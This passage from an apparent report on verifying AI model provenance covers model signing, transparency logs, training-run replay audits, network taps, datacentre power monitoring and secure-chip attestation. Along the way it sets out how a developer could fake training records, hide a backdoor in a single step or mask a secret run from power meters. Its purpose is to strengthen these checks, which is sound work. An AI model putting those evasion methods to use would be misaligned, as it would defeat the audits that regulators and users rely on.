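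A dishonest log operator could also keep two versions of the log, showing one to the hospital and the other to everyone else. Each version would pass the test with A and B. A log alone can't rule out this split-view attack, because somebody has to compare the roots that different users see. Google (2025) therefore goes too far when it recommends Sigstore partly on the ground that such attacks are impossible, so that every user gets the same model. Monitors and witnesses can make the comparison, and Josefsson cites them when he argues that relying on one central log is not a major problem. Even an honestly run log wouldn't stop the developer from signing two different files, giving one to the auditor and running the other. Both signings would be in the log, but someone would have to notice them and ask why.

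### Who signs models in late 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, shortly before *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of the signing software. Sigstore's list of adopters says NVIDIA began in July 2025, but NVIDIA and CoSAI both say March. IBM signs all the checkpoints of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. Version 1.1.1 of the software, from October 2025, was labelled "Alpha".

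NVIDIA's published instructions for checking a model use a company certificate and don't involve a transparency log. A customer who follows them can detect an altered model. But if someone stole NVIDIA's key and signed a bad model, NVIDIA would have no public log in which to discover the extra signature.

Google's open-source security team has tried a different arrangement with Kaggle, a Google site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account, and records the signing in Sigstore's log. This is convenient, and probably the only way to get most hobbyists to sign models. The signature shows which account uploaded the model, but the uploader may have had no part in training it.

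The same gap appears in NVIDIA's catalogue, which includes Llama models trained by Meta. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how to check one of these against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check confirms that NVIDIA published this copy, but doesn't involve Meta's signature. The version in the example is labelled "bf16-tool-calling-fix", so it may differ slightly from what Meta released. Someone who sees "Signed" beside "Llama" could easily assume that Meta signed the model.

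In all these cases, customers can download the model. The developer in the invented case keeps C on its own machines, so the hospital has no files to hash. An auditor who received a copy could run the check, and the hospital would then rely on the auditor.

### From signed files to signed claims

CoSAI distinguishes claims about a file's integrity, how it was produced, and its properties, such as a test score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". Anyone with the files can check their integrity by computing the hashes, but for provenance, the signature shows only that A made the claim. Sigstore's guide is therefore right about integrity, but not about provenance, when it says users can check for themselves that claims about both are true, without just trusting the trainer.

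Such claims are usually written in a format from in-toto, a framework for signed records of the steps in making software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which lists files with their hashes, and a predicate, which describes them. Another field gives the predicate's type so that programs can read it correctly. An OMS signature is already an in-toto statement, but its predicate only identifies the parts of the model. To make a claim about the training run, the developer could sign a further statement with C as its subject and a predicate such as "product of run R, trained on the data with this Merkle root".

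People working on OMS differ on where to put these claims. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues planned to add details such as training data sources and hardware to the OMS signature format. ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on the project's discussion page, would keep each claim in its own signed statement. Otherwise, an auditor's report added a year later could invalidate the original signature, depending on how the files are arranged. But somebody can remove a separate statement without breaking the signature on the model, so C would still pass if the developer quietly withdrew its statement about R's training data. ralphbean suggests that recipients have a policy listing the statements they require. Separate statements seem better for a model that several parties will examine over the years, but the hospital would need to know which ones to ask for.

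Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a list of what a developer should sign about training:

- the datasets, with their versions and the rules for sampling from them
- the training code and its configuration
- the software environment
- the main settings, such as the learning rate and random seeds
- the type of processor and its supporting software
- the start and end times, a fingerprint of the logs, and the hashes of the resulting files

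Six more claims describe the release, covering the model's identity, its file format, any program code inside it, the results of security scans, a summary of basic tests, and the permissions it needs to run. A company would check both sets of claims at a "promotion gate", then allow the model into its systems, block it or hold it for a person to examine. In the worked example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and comes in a format that can run hidden code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing.

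The regulator in the invented case would still lack its most important number, because the list includes the type of processor and the running time but not how many processors the developer used or how much computation they did. The list also has no separate entry for a parent model, although a model like the K2-Horizon flagship comes from several runs. The settings and processor details would be recorded as hashes, which a relying party can't read. The developer would have to add a random number to each detail before hashing it, as in a commitment, because such predictable details are otherwise easy to guess.

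The gate has no test results yet. In their position paper, Tan and colleagues propose measuring how many threats it would catch and how much it would slow people down. They also accept that scanning can't reliably find a subtle backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a rare input).

### Taking the pen away from the developer

A developer that writes and signs all these claims itself can make false ones. In two prototypes, the computer system that runs the training produces the record instead.

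Developers often rent computing from another company, so *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) puts a recording program on that company's machines. The program hashes all of a training job's inputs and outputs, and tracks changes to the weights and settings during the job. It runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can prove which software it loaded. When the job ends, the program signs the record with a key generated inside that environment.

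Each record also includes the hashes of the records for its inputs. If one job cleaned the data, training run R used it, and a third job compressed the resulting model, the compression record would point to R's record, which would point to the data-cleaning record. An auditor could follow these links backward to see if a step was missing or out of order. Atlas stores the records in a modified version of Rekor, together with the expected hashes of approved files and software.

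Spoczynski and colleagues tested this on two fairly small jobs, further training BERT (an early language model) and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer. They describe this testing as preliminary. Support for attesting graphics processors, which do most of the computation in large runs, was still immature. They also assume the chips have no known flaws and exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

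Atlas lists model producers among the parties who might cheat, for instance by misreporting what went into a model. Yet it assumes that the transparency service, which stores the records and expected values, is honest, and it expects model vendors to run some of these services. If the developer of C ran the service for C, Atlas would be trusting the company it is meant to check.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) relies on the training platform instead of special chips. Developers can upload a dataset, a starting model and settings to the platform but can't run their own code on it. The platform trains the model by a fixed procedure, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record called an AI bill of materials. Making the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

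AIBoMGen is closer to an apostille than the other schemes are, because the platform, not the developer, signs this record after observing part of the process. That observation goes further than an apostille in one respect, since the Competent Authority never watches the nurse take her exams. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform.

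However, developers lose most of their freedom under this system. The prototype accepts only approved procedures in one software framework, TensorFlow, for tasks such as classifying images. It would have been useless for K2-Horizon, where every rollback, change of data and merger would have needed a procedure approved in advance. Vandendriessche and colleagues call their system a proof of concept and recognise that it could fail if an attacker broke out of the isolated training environment or stole the platform's key, which signs every record. The platform would also record the hash of a poisoned dataset as it would any other.

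### A specimen entry for checkpoint C

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is the most complete design for linking these records. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The draft is dated 31 March 2026 and has an expiry date of 2 October 2026. There appears to be no newer version. A related draft, *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), runs until January 2027, but it covers signed receipts for single answers and doesn't replace Sharif's.

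Sharif's chain begins with a signed record of the training data, followed by records for the weights, any compressed copy, the deployment and each answer. Each record after the first contains the hash of the one before. The record for the weights includes an identifier for the training run, which an OMS signature lacks. The draft's examples give the issuers different names, such as "training-pipeline-ca" and "model-signing-ca", but they all depend on the developer's own root key, so they are not separate officials like those in a legalisation chain. Sharif acknowledges that someone who stole the root key could forge the entire chain.

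A register entry for C could combine Sharif's record for the weights with a Sigstore identity and a log. The details below are invented:

| Field | Entry for checkpoint C |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 |
| Date recorded | 2 June 2026 |
| Model | C |
| Hash of the weights | The root of a Merkle tree over C's layers |
| Training run | R |
| Training-data record | The hash of the developer's signed statement about the data |
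| Signing identity | The developer's release account |
| Login confirmed by | The account provider |
| Signature | The developer's |
| Proof of entry | The log's signed root, with the hashes that connect the entry to it |

Set beside the ten items of an apostille, it looks like this:

| No. | Apostille item | Counterpart in the entry for C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Country | None |
| 2 | has been signed by | The developer's release account |
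| 3 | acting in the capacity of | None |
| 4 | bears the seal / stamp of | None, though a company certificate would name the developer |
| 5 | at | None |
| 6 | the | 2 June 2026 |
| 7 | by | None; the log operator has only recorded the signing |
| 8 | No | 48,213 |
| 9 | Seal / stamp | None |
| 10 | Signature | None; the log's signature covers only its root |

The missing place of issue hardly matters for a log that anyone can consult online, but the missing country is more serious because the regulator can't tell from the entry which state's law applies to the signer.

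The lack of an entry for capacity is a more serious problem. A signature from the release account shows that someone with access to the account signed C, but not that this person was entitled to speak for the company about run R. An engineer on another team could have the password. Sigstore also accepts identities that belong to automated processes, such as a particular publishing script on GitHub. Such an identity narrows down how the signing happened, but it doesn't show that anyone with authority approved the statement. A company certificate could include a job title if the issuing office checked the title and cancelled the certificate when the person changed jobs. A Competent Authority has to do the same work when a registrar retires.

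The certifier's seal and signature have no real counterpart either. The certificate service signs to confirm that somebody logged in to the account, and the log operator signs to confirm that the entry is in the log. Neither checks the signer against a specimen signature or verifies what position they hold.

The entry identifies the document better than a paper apostille does, because the hash ties it to one exact set of weights. It also names the run and points to a statement about the data, but all of this extra information comes from the developer.

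If a platform like AIBoMGen's had trained C and signed the entry, the platform could fill in items 7, 9 and 10. The regulator would still have to find out who had appointed the platform and whether its own country accepted the appointment.

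## Tying a checkpoint to its training run

The register entry for checkpoint C names training run R, but the regulator has only the developer's word that C came from R. To check this, an auditor needs a definition of "came from" precise enough that a false claim could be detected.

### What "came from" means

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes training as a series of steps, each of which takes the run's complete state and one batch of data and produces the next complete state. The complete state is what a full checkpoint holds, including the optimizer's running averages. On this basis, C came from R if an unbroken sequence of steps leads from R's starting state to C, and every step applies R's stated rules to R's stated data.

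The optimizer's averages belong in the definition because the weights alone don't determine the result of the next training step. Suppose a model has a single weight, 2.00. At each step the optimizer computes a new average, nine-tenths of the old average plus one-tenth of the new gradient (the direction and size of change computed from the batch), and subtracts a tenth of that average from the weight. If the gradient is 1 and the old average was 0.5, the new average is 0.55 and the weight becomes 1.945. If somebody restored the same weight and used the same data but reset the average to zero, the new average would be 0.1 and the weight would become 1.99.

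The sequence also needs a starting point that an auditor can check. OPEN-1B, the repeatable training run by Donaghy and colleagues, began with random weights that anyone can regenerate from the seed 42. If R began with an existing model, the sequence covers only what happened afterwards, and that model needs a lineage of its own. ReplayAudit, Xia and colleagues' system for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model, takes the original model as given.

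One false step invalidates the sequence even if every later step is correct. If the developer secretly altered the weights at step 51, they could still compute step 52 correctly from the altered weights, and an auditor who checked only step 52 would find nothing wrong.

### Resumed, averaged, distilled and compressed models

A resumed run fits the definition if the developer restored the complete state. Engineering problems split the OPEN-1B run into seven segments. Each new segment started from the latest checkpoint and repeated some steps from the previous segment, so the team validated the restart by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps. An outsider can make the same comparison only with the original data. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) records a resumption in which all 338 weight entries and all 29 optimizer entries matched, but the original values are missing, so nobody can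 independently repeat the comparison.

Partway through training the K2-Horizon flagship, the team discarded the optimizer's averages, which changed the state in a way that no training step would have. That doesn't make the model suspect, but the developer would have to declare the reset as a separate operation. Some irregularities can be written into the rules beforehand. Under OPEN-1B's rules, training skipped five updates whenever the gradient grew too large, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. An auditor who didn't know the rule would see ten missing updates and might reasonably suspect cheating.

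An average of two checkpoints is harder to tie to a training run. If a weight is 0.2 in one checkpoint and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.4 in the average. The run never produced that averaged set of weights, even if both parents came from R. The developer could accurately describe C as the average of two named checkpoints of R, and anyone with both files could confirm it in minutes. But the average alone doesn't identify its parents, since 0.1 and 0.7 also give 0.4, so the developer has to record the parents' hashes when it makes the average.

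A model's lineage record can be accurate and still omit that the model learned from another model's outputs. Suppose a developer started with random weights and trained them on answers collected from a competitor's service. Every step would follow the rules, and an auditor who repeated the steps would get the recorded results. The record could still omit the competitor's model because the developer never used its weights, only text it produced, which a training program treats like any other text.

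*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports training DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a member of the DeepSeek-V4 family, for 800 further steps on 50,000 self-distilled examples, so the teacher and the parent are apparently the same model. The weights would show that the new checkpoint descends from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only a record of the examples' origin would show that DeepSeek-V4-Flash also generated the text. Relying parties who care about imitation therefore need a signed statement about the origin of the data as well as a lineage for the weights.

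A compressed copy is simpler to check, because anyone with C, the conversion program and its settings can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. As with averages, the result doesn't identify its source. If the program rounds every weight to one decimal place, 0.337 and 0.312 both become 0.3, so the developer should record the hash of the original next to the hash of the copy. Some conversion methods also use sample data to choose how to round, and then the auditor needs the same samples.

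Besides training steps, the lineage of a real product has to list every reset, average and conversion, with hashes of the inputs and outputs of each.

### Commit, seal, challenge, replay

Auditors can redo averages and conversions in full because they take little compute. Training takes too much compute to repeat in full, so an auditor has to choose which parts to repeat. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the developer save checkpoints and a list of the batches used between them, so that a verifier could recompute any steps it chose. They argued that forging such a log would take at least as much work as training the model. Other researchers soon disputed this. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) concluded that the check was not robust. They identified its tolerance for numerical noise as a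 root problem and commitments as a promising direction.

ReplayAudit uses commitments and, in place of a tolerance, requires an exact match. Its procedure has four main stages:

1. Before training, the developer and the customer fix the rules, the starting model and the dataset by publishing their hashes. During training, the developer commits to a record of every step, which covers the state before, the batch and the state after. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one. Every few steps, the developer saves a full checkpoint.
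2. After the last step, the developer seals the run by publishing a hash that covers all the records, together with the hash of the final weights. The auditor acknowledges the seal.
3. The auditor obtains a random number that nobody could have known before the seal, and uses it to choose the steps to check.
4. For each chosen step, the developer hands over the nearest earlier checkpoint, the batches and the records. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the results with the sealed records.

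If the developer saved a checkpoint every five steps and the random number corresponds to step 34, the auditor loads the checkpoint from step 30 and repeats steps 31 to 34. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) explains that repeating the calculation tests whether the developer performed the training honestly, whereas matching hashes confirm only that nobody has changed the stored records.

The challenge has to come after the seal. If the developer knew beforehand that the auditor would check steps 34 and 120, it could compute those stretches properly and invent the rest. If it learned of the choice after training but before the seal, it could repair the records for those steps. Once the seal is public, any change to a record gives a different hash.

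A developer could also try to prepare several seals, wait for the random number and submit whichever seal gave the best result. Xia and colleagues' protocol uses the first random number issued after the auditor acknowledges the seal, taken from a public beacon, a service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers. Their analysis still assumes that the developer can't choose among seals after seeing the number, so the auditor should accept only one seal per run and treat a withdrawn seal as a failure.

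A trainer who seals the run only at the end must keep all the checkpoints until then. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, reduce this storage by sealing the run in parts. The trainer commits to the checkpoints from one pass through the data, learns which stretches the verifier wants to check, keeps the checkpoints for those and deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. They acknowledge that drawing a fixed total of checks part by part has a weakness, presumably because a trainer who has seen nearly all the checks used knows that the rest of the run is fairly safe to fake.

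### How many false steps an audit catches

Suppose the auditor checks each step with probability *p*, and the run contains *k* false steps. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If the auditor checks 1% of the steps, a single false step has a 99% chance of going undetected. With ten false steps, the auditor has a 9.6% chance of finding at least one, and with a hundred, a 63% chance. A 95% chance requires about 299 false steps, since the chance of missing all *k* false steps is 0.99^*k*. In a run as long as OPEN-1B's, that is less than 0.4% of the steps.

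Xia and colleagues calculate the chance of detection when the auditor checks exactly 10 of a run's 200 steps. It is 5.00% with one false step, 22.83% with five and 40.85% with ten. The formula above, with *p* at 5%, gives 5.00%, 22.62% and 40.13%. The results differ slightly because, in the formula, the number of checks can vary from one audit to the next.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a share *s* of the run is false and the auditor checks *n* randomly chosen stretches, the chance of detection is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. If the developer faked a tenth of the run, 29 checks give the auditor a 95% chance of noticing, however many stretches the run has. If only one step is false, the chance equals the share of the run that the auditor repeats, so a 95% chance requires repeating 95% of the run.

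These numbers should reassure the regulator more than the hospital. The regulator mainly worries that the developer misreported the run on a large scale, for example by inventing whole stretches of it, and a modest number of checks would probably expose that. The hospital might worry that somebody planted a backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few data points can be enough to plant one, and each step in the main phase of their run used 1,152 passages of text. All the harmful examples could in principle fit into one step, which a 1% audit would almost certainly miss, although later training might weaken their effect.

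Donaghy and colleagues would deal with this by having many volunteers each certify individual steps until they had covered the whole run. The original training took 27.8 days on 48 processors, or about 3.7 years of work for one processor. A few hundred volunteers could certify all of it, but only because the team published its data, code and checkpoints. The developer of C is unlikely to publish these.

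### Choosing steps that look unusual

ReplayAudit tries to get more from a small number of checks by focusing on suspicious steps. The developer reports the training error and the size of the weight change at every step. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these readings are, then takes about 80% of its checks from the top 15% and the rest from the remaining steps. Unusual readings only influence which steps the auditor repeats and don't count as violations.

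In the main demonstration, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps, saving a checkpoint every five steps. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Before training, they planted a false error reading at step 19, a false report of the weight change at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. A random draw picked ten steps to check, including 35 and 51. The checking program accepted the first seven, then rejected step 35 because the record gave a weight change of zero and the repeated calculation gave about 0.085. The program stopped there, before reaching step 51. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 caught the other two planted errors.

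This audit took about 145 seconds, and the training had taken 363. Although the program visited only eight of the ten chosen steps, it had to repeat 34 steps, some more than once, to reach them from the saved checkpoints. So an auditor who checks a tenth of the steps shouldn't expect the audit to take only a tenth as long as training.

Xia and colleagues then tested whether the ranking saved time on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They planted errors in separate runs and worked out how many checks would give a 90% chance of picking at least one false step. Then they timed audits of that size on a single honest run.

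| Planted errors | Checks with purely random choice | Checks with ranking | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high, 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Learning rate four times too high, 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| Update skipped, 5 steps | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

The ranking helped catch the learning-rate errors because they made the readings jump. The five skipped updates didn't stand out, so most of the checks went to the wrong steps. Results were similar in 200-step runs on the 7-billion-parameter model. With ten checks and five false steps, the chance of checking at least one false step rose from 22.83% to 64% for the learning-rate errors, but fell to about 5% in two of the three runs with skipped updates.

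A real auditor couldn't set the number of checks this way, because it wouldn't know how many steps were false or how they ranked. The developer also writes the readings used to rank the steps. When Xia and colleagues replaced the readings at the false steps with smoother ones, the ranked audit needed 92 checks for a 90% chance, while a random audit needed 74. The regulator would probably do better with random checks, which are slower in the favourable cases but don't depend on anything the developer reports.

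Nguyen and colleagues found a related limit on what training readings alone can show. In 2,700 runs of very small models, none of their statistical tests could separate honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine readings. Repeating the calculation exposed the fabricated runs. The training charts that developers publish are therefore weak evidence that a run took place as described.

ReplayAudit doesn't try to detect harmful data that the developer declared, since training on that data is consistent with the record. It also assumes that the auditor isn't colluding with the developer. A passed audit shows that the checked stretches of training match the sealed records, but as Xia and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish that the whole history is correct or how much computing the developer used. Replaying the declared steps wouldn't reveal whether the developer of C had abandoned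 several branches of R or carried out another run that it never mentioned.

The prototype also left out parts of the design. It drew its random numbers on the local machine after the seal, without a public beacon, and it compared hashes of individual batches without proving that the batches belonged to the agreed dataset.

### Exact and approximate matches

An exact match is the easiest result to interpret, but the auditor has to reproduce every rounding. ReplayAudit does this by requiring the same type of processor and the same software as the original run. Under those conditions, Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched bit for bit. The settings that make this possible slowed the 7-billion-parameter model's training by 13% to 50%, and the slowdown was greater for longer passages of text.

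Donaghy and colleagues removed the need for matching processors. Their software adds numbers in one fixed order everywhere and calculates each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the training text doesn't depend on how many machines are working. To repeat a step on one machine, the auditor's program does the work of each of the 48 original processors in turn, then combines the results in the order the cluster used. The hashing alone added about 6 seconds to a step that typically took 28, partly because the system had to copy the state out of the graphics processors first. ReplayAudit's hashing added less than 1%, but it only had to cover LoRA's small set of added weights.

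In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) accept approximate matches. Before the run, they repeat some honest training on ten kinds of processor and measure how much the gradients differ. They multiply those differences by a safety factor of three to set the limit for the audit. After the developer has committed to its checkpoints, a committee repeats randomly chosen stretches of the run and rejects any whose gradients differ by more than this limit.

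This lets the developer use ordinary, fast training software. On a 4-billion-parameter language model, the system added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurements. The developer could keep one checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of one at every step, which cut the stored evidence by a factor of almost 2,000. When Su and colleagues applied a boundary measured on one dataset to another, the system rejected at most 1.1% of the stretches of honest training. It caught every attack they tried, including one designed with full knowledge of the boundary.

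That last result is encouraging, though Jia and colleagues had also tested Proof-of-Learning against the forgeries they could think of. OVIG aims to detect only deviations that show up in the gradients, and it excludes direct attacks on the optimizer's averages. It also relies on an honest majority in the committee and on a cash deposit that the developer loses if it fails the audit. Losing the deposit might deter a contractor, but it would matter much less to a developer with a billion-dollar product at stake.

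### Replay on the developer's own machine

All these schemes require the developer to show checkpoints and training data to somebody else. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) aims to avoid most of that disclosure by running the checking program on the developer's machine during training.

Saving the full state at every step would be far too slow, so the program records a short sketch of the weights, computed by multiplying them by fixed numbers and adding the results. Suppose a model has two weights, 5 and 10, and the fixed numbers are 0.6 and 0.8. The sketch is 3 + 8 = 11. If somebody changes the first weight to 6, the sketch becomes 11.6, which reveals the change. To keep the sketch at 11, they would have to change both weights, for example to 9 and 7. In a real model with many such sums, a change that leaves the sketch intact has to spread over many weights. This makes it easier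 to catch by comparing a few randomly chosen weights.

At each step, the program records sketches of the weights before and after, a hash of the optimizer's state and hashes of the batch. It then makes a random draw that depends on this record, and in about 1% of cases it immediately repeats the step and compares the results. As in ReplayAudit, the commitment comes before the challenge, but here the process applies to one step at a time. To stop a trainer from restarting until no check lands on a false step, each run gets a single-use number, and an abandoned run counts as rejected.

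The verifier later needs the following:

- the full record of the run
- the starting weights and optimizer state
- the final checkpoint
- a hash of the training procedure, but not the procedure itself
- the run's single-use number

With these, the verifier can confirm that the checkpoint belongs to the record and test whether a particular passage was in the training data. The regulator in the invented case could appoint someone to do this without learning how the developer trains its models. The appointee would still need a copy of C's weights, which are among the most closely guarded assets of a company with a closed service.

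Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. Training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long as it did without the system and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These figures come from runs split across two processors, where the program could do some of its work while the processors exchanged data.

They also report that checking 1% of the steps caught data tampering almost every time, at any level that earlier research had found harmful. In those tests, however, the altered text was spread evenly over the run, which gives the program many chances to find it, as the formula predicts. If a trainer put all the altered text into one step, the chance of detection would be about 1%.

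The greater difficulty is that the developer controls the computer that runs the checking program. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscation, which means scrambling the code so that nobody can easily read it, change it or extract its signing keys. They assume that the developer can't defeat this protection, and call that an engineering assumption. It might hold for a researcher competing for a place on their public leaderboard, but a large AI company has skilled engineers, complete access to the machine and plenty of time. If its engineers extracted the keys, they could sign a flawless record of a run that never happened. Secure chips and zero-knowledge proofs (mathematical proofs that a calculation was correct, without revealing its inputs) could replace the obfuscation, but they have drawbacks, which are covered in the next section.

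### The distance to a frontier run

The models in these tests are small by current standards. Nguyen and colleagues used networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion, and Xia and colleagues' largest model has 14 billion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion, about 13 billion of them active at a time, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026). In total parameters, it is about 20 times the size of the largest model in the ReplayAudit tests and about 140 times the largest in *Training Witnesses*. The leading closed models may well be larger, but their developers generally don't publish parameter counts.

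The runs vary in length as much as the models vary in size. Xia and colleagues' test on a 14-billion-parameter model lasted 300 steps and trained only the added LoRA weights. Of the systems described here, only OPEN-1B covers a complete pretraining run, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. That run used 400 billion tokens. The K2 Team discarded about a third as many tokens in a single rollback of 4,217 steps.

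The number of checks needed to catch large-scale fakery doesn't depend on the length of the run. Suppose R has 100,000 steps and the developer keeps a full checkpoint every 250, which divides the run into 400 stretches. An auditor who repeated 29 stretches chosen at random would have at least a 95% chance of catching a developer that had faked a tenth of them, and would use about 7% of the original computing. If the developer had faked only one step, the chance of catching it would also be about 7%.

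Storage and equipment are harder to provide. A model with 284 billion parameters takes up about 570 gigabytes in 16-bit form. If a full checkpoint is seven times as large, as *LLMTailor* reports, 400 of them would fill about 1.6 million gigabytes. Sparse checkpoints like OVIG's would take less space, but each check would then cover a longer stretch of training. An auditor can check a small model on one machine, but even a single step of a frontier run may need a cluster that few organisations outside the AI companies own.

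The numerical obstacle to exact replay seems to be shrinking. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's deterministic training software causes only a minimal loss of speed. DeepSeek built the software to find bugs and keep training stable, but exact replay also depends on determinism. An outside auditor would still need DeepSeek's software, suitable processors, and the saved checkpoints and data. DeepSeek would also have had to start committing to its records before the first training step.

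## Evidence the developer does not write itself

In a replay, the auditor checks whether the checkpoints, batches and hashes that the developer supplies are consistent with each other. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) states the weakness: "Without an independent witness, all commitments are trainer-produced." A developer could then publish consistent commitments for training that never took place, which the paper calls phantom computations.

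Suppose the developer wants to hide the run that produced C. It invents 100,000 sets of weights that change smoothly from random numbers to C, hashes each set together with the previous hash, and publishes one hash every 25 seconds for a month. A transparency log would date every entry correctly, each hash would be consistent with the one before it, and the last hash would match C. Anyone who checked only the hashes and the dates would find a perfect record of a run called R.

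Replay would expose this forgery, because repeating an invented step gives the wrong weights. But it can miss a few invented steps in an otherwise real run, and it can't reveal an undeclared run alongside R, such as one that trained a teacher model to generate R's training data.

The missing evidence has to come from something the developer doesn't control or can't fake. Researchers have proposed devices on the cluster's cables, chips that sign a report of the software they load, and mathematical proofs.

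### Taps on the cables

A large training run uses thousands of processors across many servers, which exchange results at every step. A network tap copies this traffic. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor owns the tap, which hashes the messages.

Suppose a tiny model has two layers, each on its own server. The first server multiplies the input, 2, by its weight, 3, and sends 6 to the second. The tap records the hash of 6. If the developer later claims that the weight was 4, repeating the step gives 8, whose hash doesn't match. To support the false claim, the developer would have had to send 8 down the cable at the time. A phantom run would therefore need real traffic, and to know what to send, the developer would have to do the calculation for any step that the auditor might check.

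The tap can also be used to count training steps, because each step produces a known number of exchanges. If the record lists 100,000 steps and the tap recorded enough traffic for 130,000, the developer ran 30,000 steps that it didn't declare, presumably including abandoned branches.

Relying parties have to trust the tap and whoever installed it, and the design doesn't address collusion between the tap and the trainer. A cheaper version uses a programmable network card that signs its own hashes. Developers could deploy it on existing clusters, but relying parties would have to trust the card's manufacturer and its software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the card a stopgap and want physical taps for any agreement that has to withstand a well-resourced cheater.

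Neither version captures the traffic between processors inside one server. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers taps on individual chips very difficult because their connections carry terabytes per second. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and have more open specifications, but the auditor still needs an exact map from the numbers in the model to the bytes on the cable. NVIDIA's communication software doesn't provide a stable map, and nobody has built an open, formally verified tap that can hash traffic at the required speeds.

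*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network tap at the edge of the data centre that would hash all data entering or leaving. The auditor would receive only the hashes, but could later demand that the developer send the data behind any of them to a protected facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random demands would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

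Their design tries to protect both the developer and the auditor. Optical splitters divide the light in the fibre, so the developer can watch every hash on its way to the auditor and confirm that no secrets travel with it. The device also rewrites spare fields in the messages and adjusts their timing, since a developer could hide data in either. The design assumes that somebody physically monitors the building for other ways to get data out. The tap aims to stop the developer from getting the weights from a secret training run out unnoticed, but it doesn't directly prevent the run itself.

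A power meter provides much simpler evidence. Processors in a large training run work in step, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting that rhythm. In simulations where the operator hid nothing, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight evasion strategies worked, varying the amount of work per step enormously. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result with this strategy. A regulator could use such a meter to learn that a second run had taken place, but not which model it produced.

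### Chips that sign a report of their software

Secure chips put the witness inside the developer's own machine. Atlas, the recording program described earlier, already runs in a chip's protected area, or trusted execution environment. The procedure by which such a chip convinces an outsider is called remote attestation. For a training job, it works roughly as follows:

1. The chip loads the training program into the protected area and computes a hash of it.
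2. The program reads the data and settings, hashes them, trains the model and hashes the result.
3. The program hands these hashes to the chip. The chip adds the hash of the program itself and signs everything with a key that the operator can't read. The signed report is called a quote.
4. The auditor checks the signature, then checks the manufacturer's certificate for the key, which shows that it belongs to a genuine chip.
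5. The auditor compares the program's hash with that of a program whose code somebody has examined.

If the developer added one line to the program to slip in extra data, the hash in the report would change and the auditor wouldn't recognise it. An ordinary computer running the approved program could produce the same hashes, but it couldn't sign them with a certified key. To check what a machine is running now, the auditor also sends a random number for the chip to include, so that the operator can't answer with an old report.

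In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built a program that trains small models inside the protected area of an Intel processor and issues a signed statement with the hashes of the model, its architecture and the dataset. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the time, but the baseline was training that already ran inside the protected area, on an ordinary processor without graphics chips. Their largest model had under 15 million parameters, and one with 2 million took about 59 hours to train.

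Laminator relies on the manufacturer to vouch for the chip and on other certifiers to vouch for what the chip can't measure, such as where a dataset came from. Someone also has to approve each program, because an auditor can't tell from a hash alone whether the program is any good. Duddu and colleagues give the example of training with differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about individual records. The attestation would confirm that the program used the method, but not that the programmers had implemented it correctly.

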